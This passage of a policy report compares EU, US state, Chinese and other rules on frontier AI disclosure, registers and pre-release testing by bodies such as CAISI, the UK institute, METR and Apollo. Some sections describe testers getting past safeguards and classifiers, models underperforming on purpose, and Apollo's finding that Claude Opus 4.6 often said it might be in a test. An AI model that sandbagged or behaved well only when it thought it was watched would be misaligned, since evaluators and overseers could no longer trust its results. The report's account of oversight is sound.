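The Model Report must describe every safety measure in place and the limits of each. It must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the safety margin, and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For instance, a developer might argue that its model is safe because a filter blocks questions about pathogens. If users then find a reliable way around the filter, the argument fails and the developer must update the report.

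After confirming an update, the developer has five business days to give it to the AI Office. If the developer itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. In this respect, the voluntary code is stricter than the rules for certified high-risk systems, whose certificates can last four years.

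The Model Report also includes a model specification, which states how the developer intends the model to behave. It covers the principles the model should follow, which take priority, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes this commitment as formalising an existing practice, since OpenAI has a "Model Spec" and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models.

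State law addresses safeguards mainly by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety policy called a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten topics, including the capability thresholds that would signal a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the developer reviews all this before a release. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

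The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law then requires it to follow them. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A weak framework is therefore lawful, and promising more increases the company's legal risk, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

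### Outside evaluators

Signatories of the EU code must normally have independent external evaluators assess a model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions: the model is comparable in safety to a proven one, or the developer could not secure suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

If the developer used outside evaluators, it must explain in the Model Report why it chose them, describe the access and resources they had, and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators may instead send the details about access directly to the AI Office. If the developer used none, it must show which exception applied. Officials can then judge how thorough an outside evaluation was, and can ask a developer with large resources why it found no suitable evaluator.

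The state laws require much less. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators could simply report that. From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual outside audit, but the audit will cover the company's compliance with the law.

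### California, New York and Illinois compared

The three laws share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. That seems right for the contents of transparency reports, since one report can meet the requirements of all three states. The standard could still be short-lived. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

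| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Model above 10^26 operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Same | Same, but with machine-readable summaries |
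| Published safety framework (large developers) | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the full text |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

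The differences in wording may matter in court. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A paragraph of general intentions might satisfy California's law but not New York's, so a company that wants one framework for the whole country is safer writing it to New York's standard. The New York office in charge can also consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the state's rules may diverge further from California's.

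The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires transparency reports from 2027, when it takes effect, because it sets no separate starting date for them, but it does not require a framework until 2028. During the year between, large developers must summarise risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice they will already have one, because California requires it.

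In all three states, a substantial modification to a model requires a new transparency report, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. Companies that improve their models in small steps have an incentive to define the term narrowly. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership details with a state office.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, but only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish.

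### A system card compared with the requirements

Developers usually publish test results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, and all three state laws accept one as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the same day that California's governor approved SB 53. Its card therefore shows roughly how much a leading developer disclosed before the state laws applied.

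| Item | Who is entitled to it | In the Sonnet 4.5 card? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Public (state laws) | Yes, including tests related to weapons and cyberattacks |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Public (state laws) | Yes, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| Sources of training data | Public (EU summary) | In part: general categories, without a list of scraped domains |
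| Number of parameters | EU authorities and customers | No |
| Training compute | EU authorities | No |
| Model specification | AI Office (Model Report) | No full specification |

Anthropic may have complied with the law despite the missing items. Developers must disclose parameters, compute and the specification to authorities or customers, but can do so privately, and the training-data summary is a separate document.

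The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that the card does not mention Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and instead emphasises reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. The code requires an explanation of which principle should take priority when two conflict, which an account of how a company trained a model does not provide. A link to a separate specification would meet this requirement.

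The card already included the main disclosures that California would require of large developers three months later. For a company like Anthropic, the main change is that it can now be penalized for omitting these disclosures or misleading readers. The law should make more difference to developers that had published little.

### What developers publish in practice

Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the 2025 index changed the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test and a different group. Companies disclosed especially little about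 training data and compute, the two subjects on which the state frontier laws require no disclosure.

Early compliance with the EU's duty to publish a summary of training data was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for summaries published by 12 January 2026. They found five, none from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models since the template for these summaries appeared in July 2025. The Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, so the count mostly shows how little they did while they faced no penalty.

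The same researchers built a checklist of 242 questions for judging a summary. Some concern transparency, such as whether the information is clear, complete and consistent, and others concern usefulness, such as whether a reader can find and understand it. The checklist's length suggests that a developer could easily complete the whole template without giving rightsholders any information they could act on.

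Published safety policies also have large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

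These scores measure what the documents contain, and a company may have a risk officer its framework doesn't mention. Still, the study appeared in December 2025, a month before California began requiring large developers to describe their internal governance. The law doesn't specify what that governance must be, so a framework could meet the requirement and still score badly.

### Trade secrets and security

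Developers object that disclosure gives away what they spent heavily to learn. How to choose and mix training data is among the most valuable things a developer knows, and a competitor that learned it could save months of experiments. The Commission replies that its template does not require developers to reveal the exact mix of sources or precisely how they curate the data. The template requires the least detail about private sources.

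This answers most of the commercial objection, but it makes the summary less useful to the people it is meant to help. A rightsholder who wants to enforce her copyright needs to know whether the developer used her work, and she often can't find that out from the summary. The Commission argues that the Act requires only a "summary", comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. That is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves small rightsholders dependent on a developer's goodwill or on a court.

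The security objection to disclosure concerns details of tests and safeguards. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could show others how to do the same, and a list of what a filter misses would mainly help people trying to get past it. Both the EU code and the state laws therefore allow developers to remove such details from what they publish.

The EU and the two states differ over who sees the unredacted documents. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the Act obliges the Office to protect trade secrets. In California and New York, a developer that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Neither state assigns anyone to compare the two versions routinely.

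Suppose a developer reports that its model scored below the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge, but redacts the questions. Readers can check that the company followed its own policy, but they can't tell whether the questions were hard enough to make the result meaningful. The AI Office can examine the test in detail, if it has staff who understand the biology. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to read the unredacted documents, but its job is to check compliance with the law, which does not specify how hard the questions must be.

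## How do registers of AI systems and developers work?

The EU is building a public database where developers must register each AI system with a listed high-risk purpose before they release it. New York and Illinois will instead keep lists of companies, and a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a statement. Neither approach makes developers wait for official approval of the system or model. China also calls its procedure "filing", but officials there must normally test a chatbot and give it a number before it can open to the public.

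### What goes into the EU database

*Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended AI Act, requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to register itself and the system in an EU database before release. The database does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system before they start.

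According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database's website, the company that sells the CV-screening tool would first prove its identity and register as a developer, then fill in one online form per system. The form asks for contact details, the tool's name and purpose, a basic description of the data it uses and how it works, whether it is still on sale, and the member states where it is available. The company also attaches its declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

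The instructions are probably the most informative part for an outsider, because the Act requires developers to describe in them how accurate the system is and where it is known to fail. But each developer picks its own measures of accuracy, so a reader may struggle to compare two hiring tools.

The form in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* asks for a notified body's certificate only "where applicable", and a biometric developer that has fully applied harmonised standards may not have one. The same questions and answers therefore overstate the rule by saying that biometric systems also need a copy of the certificate.

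Most entries will be public, and the European Commission's *Article 71* says the information should be easy to navigate and machine-readable. A journalist could download the entries and count the hiring tools on sale in Spain. Entries for systems still in real-world testing will be visible only to the authorities, unless the developer agrees to publish them.

The database will contain much less information about who uses these systems. A public hospital that screens applicants with the tool must link its own entry to the developer's and summarise its fundamental rights assessment and any required data protection assessment. A private hospital using the same tool does not have to register, although a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets it do so voluntarily. An applicant rejected by the private hospital could therefore look up the tool but would depend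 on the hospital to tell her it had been used.

Officials can use an entry to find the developer, check when a certificate expires and decide whose technical documentation to request. Article 49 gives them no power to refuse an entry or delay a release while they read it.

### Systems for policing and migration

Biometric, law-enforcement and migration systems go into a secure part of the EU database if they are used for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these areas can see it. A stadium's face-recognition system would have a public entry, but the entry would be restricted if the same software were sold to the police.

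The restricted entries are also shorter, so even the supervisors see less in them than the public sees about a hiring tool.

| Information in the entry | High-risk system | High-risk system for policing or migration | System judged not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, name, purpose, status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and how the system works | Yes | No | No |
| Notified body's certificate, if any | Yes | No | No |
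| Member states where it is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Who can see the entry | Public | Certain authorities | Public |

A police force that registers its use of a system gives its name, the name of the person who filed the entry and a link to the developer's entry. Unlike a public hospital, it does not have to summarise its impact assessments.

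Keeping some of this from the public makes sense because a smuggler could exploit a list of what each border post can detect. But that does not explain why the supervisors' own entries omit the certificate. Supervisors can still demand it from the developer.

### Systems that developers judge not to be high-risk

A developer that uses the exemption in Article 6(3) must still register the system. Suppose a company sells software that finds duplicate job applications, and concludes that this is only a narrow procedural task. Its public entry includes the software's purpose and the exemption the company relies on, but no longer includes the reasons the exemption applies.

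This short entry was a compromise. The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for these systems. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole. The final law kept the duty "albeit with reduced information requirements", according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. The AI Omnibus removed the summary of the developer's reasons and the list of member states from the entry. The European Parliament and Council argue in a recital that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

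The critics were right to defend the entry, because without it an authority would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves, and so no way to choose which ones to examine. The deletions make that choice harder, because an official who reads "duplicate detection" and "narrow procedural task" can't tell whether the software also scores the applicants, and a German official can't tell whether anyone sells it in Germany.

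For policing and migration, the entry for an exempt system omits even the exemption the developer relied on. Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted fields, apparently because the legislators forgot to correct the reference.

### Is the database running?

The European Commission will not open its database of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027, according to Henning's (2026) Euractiv article *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. A website at a Commission address, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, already calls itself the official database, but it is labelled "POC", which presumably stands for "proof of concept".

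It is less clear when the duty to register begins. The AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. Henning points out that companies might therefore have had to register by 2 August 2026, even though the database did not exist.

The better reading is that nobody has to register before 2 December 2027. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems and to systems exempted under Article 6(3), and the legislators postponed Section 1, which contains the rules that create both categories. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act as a whole also treats registration as one of the duties for high-risk systems and says those duties start in December 2027 for listed purposes.

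The database will be far from complete when it opens, because systems on sale before the rules apply are largely exempt. MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that developers have the most reason to release riskier systems before the deadline, because those systems face the most obligations. If he is right, the database will lack some of the systems that officials most need to know about.

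### New York and Illinois: registers of companies

From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* does not allow a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York State, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the cost of running the scheme.

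The statement identifies the company, its addresses and three contacts who can answer officials' questions. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. If it is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50% or more, so a listed company without an owner that large would name no owners.

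The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership or the information changes materially. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's bill copies most of this text but requires companies to renew every year with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts. Neither law makes clear whether the ownership details will also be public.

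These laws make it unlawful to operate without a statement, as a licensing law might, but neither section tells officials to judge whether a model is safe before accepting a statement, or lets them reject one because the model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is $1,000 a day. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Other penalties may apply, and a well-known company would probably file to avoid embarrassment.

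An official can use the register to find whom to contact at a company when its model causes trouble, and to see whether a foreign investor has bought a large stake. Neither statute requires a company to name its models or report their training compute or abilities, although New York's office and the Illinois agency can both add questions to the form.

### Telling the European Commission about a model

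In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission about an individual foundation model within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations, or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

The second condition can bring the deadline forward by months. Take the model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its developer uses 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

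combined speed = 10,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

time to reach the threshold = 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

time to finish training = (3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 9 million seconds, or about 104 days

Even if the developer did no planning, its notice would be due by about day 43, two months before training ended. In practice, the developer knows the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so the two weeks should run from when it settles on the plan.

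The developer can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody reported it, or if it is smaller but meets other criteria. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

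A notice brings the model to the AI Office's attention but does not oblige the developer to pause. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The notice is more useful to a regulator than New York's statement because it arrives early and concerns a particular model.

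### China: filing before launch

China began by registering services after their launch. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launching. The company describes the algorithm's type and use, and submits a self-assessment. If the filing is complete, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has 30 working days to issue a registration number, which the company must display. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended this duty to services that generate or alter text, images, audio and video.

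Article 17 of the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also requires public-facing services with the same kind of influence to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. It does not mention a licence. In practice, the CAC built a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI, which companies must complete before launch.

The developer first assesses its own service or hires an outside assessor to do it. The developer then sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list.

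Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. Local offices have since suspended services that launched without filing.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, describes how to do the self-assessment. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The developer writes three banks of questions and draws random samples from them.

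| What the test measures | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A service can pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and it can pass the second even if it answers 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse. The third test is meant to stop developers from passing the second with a model that refuses everything that sounds political. It includes harmless questions about Chinese history, culture and institutions, and the model must answer at least 285 out of 300.

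People also inspect at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable.

These numbers are more precise than anything in the EU's rules for hiring tools, which let the developer set its own limits. But a developer can game them more easily than it appears, because it writes the questions and can train the model on them beforehand, so the officials' own questioning is a better check. Most of the tests concern whether an answer is politically and legally acceptable, so a high score is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

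Outside assessors have a smaller role in China than notified bodies have in the EU. Companies may hire one to run the tests and write the report, but the CAC decides whether they can launch, even if the assessor's opinion is favourable.

A company that builds an app on a model that has already been through this procedure can use a lighter one, called registration, with the provincial office. The CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps at the end of 2024, and 346 filed services three months later. By the end of 2025, there were more than 700 filed services. Hundreds of companies have therefore completed the filing, although the list does not show how many applied and failed, or how long applicants waited. Companies do not need to file services that they use only internally.

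### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, makes developers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. They must report a high or medium classification to the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before the system goes into use. Officials therefore learn about medium-risk systems, which the EU database doesn't include. Developers also need a certificate before use for high-risk systems on a list drawn up by the prime minister, but they can assess other high-risk systems themselves. Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance, whereas the EU exempts old systems indefinitely for private users.

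South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no general register of systems. A company that is unsure whether its system is "high-impact", the Korean term closest to high-risk, can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. This avoids the weakness of the EU exemption, where the developer decides for itself, but only for companies that choose to ask. Developers of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria must send the ministry their risk management results. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea, which, like New York's statement, gives officials somebody to contact.

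### Information missing from the registers

Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a popular foundation model consistently underrates women's CVs. A European official would want a list of every hiring tool built on it. The EU database could supply a list of hiring tools, but its form has no field for the underlying model, so the official would have to ask each tool's developer. The Commission's list of models does not cover the products that other companies build with them. New York's register would name only the model's developer, and only if that developer was large enough.

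China comes closest to solving this problem. The CAC tells companies to display the name and filing number of the model behind a registered app, so officials can trace a fault in a model to at least some of the products that use it. The EU could get the same benefit by adding one field to Annex VIII.

No register records how many people a system has assessed or how often a human overruled it. An entry for a hiring tool looks the same whether two or two thousand employers use it, which makes it hard for an authority with few inspectors to decide which systems to inspect first.

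Companies that wrongly fail to register are even harder to find. A developer that relies on the EU exemption still files an entry that others can question, but one that decides its software has no listed purpose files nothing. An authority may then learn of the software only from a complaint, a competitor or the developer's own advertising.

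## Who tests frontier models before release, and with what access?

Government institutes in the US and Britain test frontier models (the most capable models of their time) before release, as do private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. All of them need the developer's consent, and none can legally stop a release. Since August 2026, the US has also had a voluntary federal framework for pre-release testing, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking and electronic spying agency. The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can compel access to a model.

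| Tester | Basis | Funding | Main subjects | Legal power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year, federal | Capabilities that affect national security | None |
| NSA and other US agencies | Executive order and voluntary framework | Federal | Hacking ability | None under the order |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary agreements | Roughly $80 million a year, government | Cyber, chemistry, biology, safeguards | None |
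| AI Office (EU) | Article 92 of the AI Act | EU budget | Legal compliance, systemic risk | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| METR | Agreements with developers | Donations | Ability to do long tasks unaided | None |
| Apollo Research | Agreements with developers | Philanthropy at first | Deception and hidden goals | None |

### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

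By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The agreements aim for information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer may still release a model after a bad result.

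CAISI has a small budget and has recently had unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST now also does his job. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

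CAISI has also stopped publishing public reports. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause them while they carried out a new executive order. In November, the Associated Press found that the reports had not resumed. A House committee has advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

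### The federal framework of August 2026

President Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

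The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January, two months before the public release. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

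Officials finished the framework by 3 August, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, and went through it with companies at the White House the next day. The companies that attended agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House did not publish it, and still had not by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The terms are known only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports the following:

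- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and clearly defines neither.
- It excludes open models.
- During the review it limits employees' access to the model, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they will release.

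The threshold is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A smaller company may therefore not know how close it is to the threshold. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that in early August a White House official would not tell reporters how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when testing would start.

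Testing near-final versions makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it leaves less time to fix the problems testers find. A developer can tighten a filter in a few days, but retraining a model may take weeks. Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

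The order states that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance", but the government may have more influence in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models or explain what authority the government used. Developers may have complied voluntarily, since they have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked several companies to pause mathematical work that could help break encryption, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

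In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. It soon signed a memorandum with its American counterpart and started joint testing. The UK government says the institute focuses mainly on cyber, chemistry and biology, along with the safeguards meant to stop misuse. Unlike CAISI, it still publishes many of its findings.

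Developers have given the institute extensive access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in configurations it did not sell, along with internal security information. The researchers also tried to get past early safeguards, using data from Anthropic's classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs). Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

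A year later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access. Only selected US organisations could use the model at first, and the institute was to receive it later. Testing after release can still find problems, but too late to influence the safeguards at launch. The institute had no legal means to object.

### Compulsory access in the EU

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a foundation model when the documents and information it requested from the developer are not enough to determine whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of that panel, to carry out the evaluation.

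The Commission can request access to a model through an API (the interface other software uses to reach it) or by other technical means, including source code. It must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline for the request, and the fines for refusing. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the model's internal testing and safeguards.

These powers are stronger than those of the American or British institutes, but they are poorly suited to routine testing before release because the Office needs grounds to begin. Establishing the first of these grounds usually takes an exchange of letters. For pre-release testing, the EU relies mainly on its code of practice, under which signatories normally bring in outside evaluators themselves.

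### Private evaluators

METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete without help. It relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have let it use their models for free. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden goals.

Both negotiate their terms with each developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes such contracts as bespoke and rarely public, and observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. For example, METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

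An outside evaluator can refuse to endorse a model or, if its contract allows, publish what it found. The developer's own testers may have more power. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What it lets a tester do | What the tester still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | See how the model treats a normal customer | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
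| A version without safeguards | Measure what the model is able to do | How well the released safeguards work |
| Visible reasoning | Look for signs of deception, or that the model suspects a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Model weights | Retrain the model, examine its internals, test it on a secure network | How the developer trained it and will deploy it |
| Internal documents and staff | Check which version this is, how it was trained and what other tests found | Anything the developer leaves out |

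Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions about dangerous pathogens. The version with safeguards refuses 190 and answers 10 correctly, so the tester knows only that the model can answer at least 10. A version without safeguards answers 160 correctly. The safeguards were blocking 150 correct answers that anyone who got around them could obtain. The tester therefore needs the version without safeguards to measure how much dangerous knowledge the model has, and the version with them to measure how well they protect against its misuse.

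Model weights are the most sensitive thing a developer can share, because anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model. Access to them also allows the most demanding tests. For example, a tester who suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose can train it briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps. A developer can allow much of this testing without handing over the weights by running the training itself on the tester's instructions, but then the tester has to trust that the developer followed them properly.

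Access to documents and staff is often more useful, for the time it takes, than other kinds of access. An engineer can explain in ten minutes that a model failed a task because of a broken tool, while an outside tester might spend days finding that out.

Most outside assessors have far less access than this. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They define four levels of assurance, with higher levels requiring assessors to take less on trust, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. The highest level, which they consider technically impossible for now, would allow an assessor to rule out serious deception by the company.

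### How long testers get

METR had access to early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks before their release in April 2025, and to GPT-5 for about four weeks that summer. The federal framework's 30-day limit is close to the time METR had with GPT-5.

Four weeks is a short time because the tasks themselves have become long. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, each of which takes the model eight hours, and tries each one five times because results vary:

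100 × 5 × 8 = 4,000 hours of running time

With 25 copies of the model running at once, the testing takes 160 hours, or almost a week without a break. People must then read a sample of the transcripts to check whether the model solved the tasks or cheated. If the developer sends a new version in the third week, the evaluator must either repeat the work or report on a version that nobody will use.

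### One test, from first access to publication

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Before the release, it asked Apollo Research to look for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. According to the model's system card, Apollo received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, so it had at most twelve days with the first and ten with the second before the release.

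Apollo's preliminary tests found no flagrant misalignment. But the model's output often included statements that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial, time-consuming new experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule, and its card describes no change resulting from Apollo's work. The public record is one paragraph in that card, with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

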